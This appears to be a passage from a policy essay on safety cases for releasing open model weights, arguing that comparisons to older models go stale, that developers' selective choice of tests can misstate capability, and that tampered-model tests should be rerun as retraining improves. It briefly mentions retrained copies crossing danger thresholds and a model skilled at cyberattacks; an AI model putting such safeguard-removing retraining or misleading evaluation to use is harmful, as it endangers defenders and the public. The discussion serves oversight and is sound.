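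Neither conclusion applies to a new model. A developer in December 2026 could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than the open-weight models already available, as OpenAI had said of gpt-oss. But those models would now include GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers found to be good at building complete cyberattacks, so the new model could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was. Being weaker than o3 was a meaningful limit in August 2025, but a model could now be much stronger than o3 and still trail the best closed models.

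The choice of tests can distort a comparison too. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as competitive with leading American models. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance, found that V4 had weaker results on several tests DeepSeek hadn't reported, including one of hacking. DeepSeek's selection made V4 look stronger than it was, but a different selection could make a dangerous model look weak.

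A safety case for published weights should state the date, models, tests and attacker's budget for each comparison. The developer should repeat the tampered-model test when retraining methods improve substantially, even though it can't recall the weights. If a retrained copy crosses the danger threshold, DNA suppliers, software companies and other defenders need to know, and the developer should stop citing the old result to support its next release.
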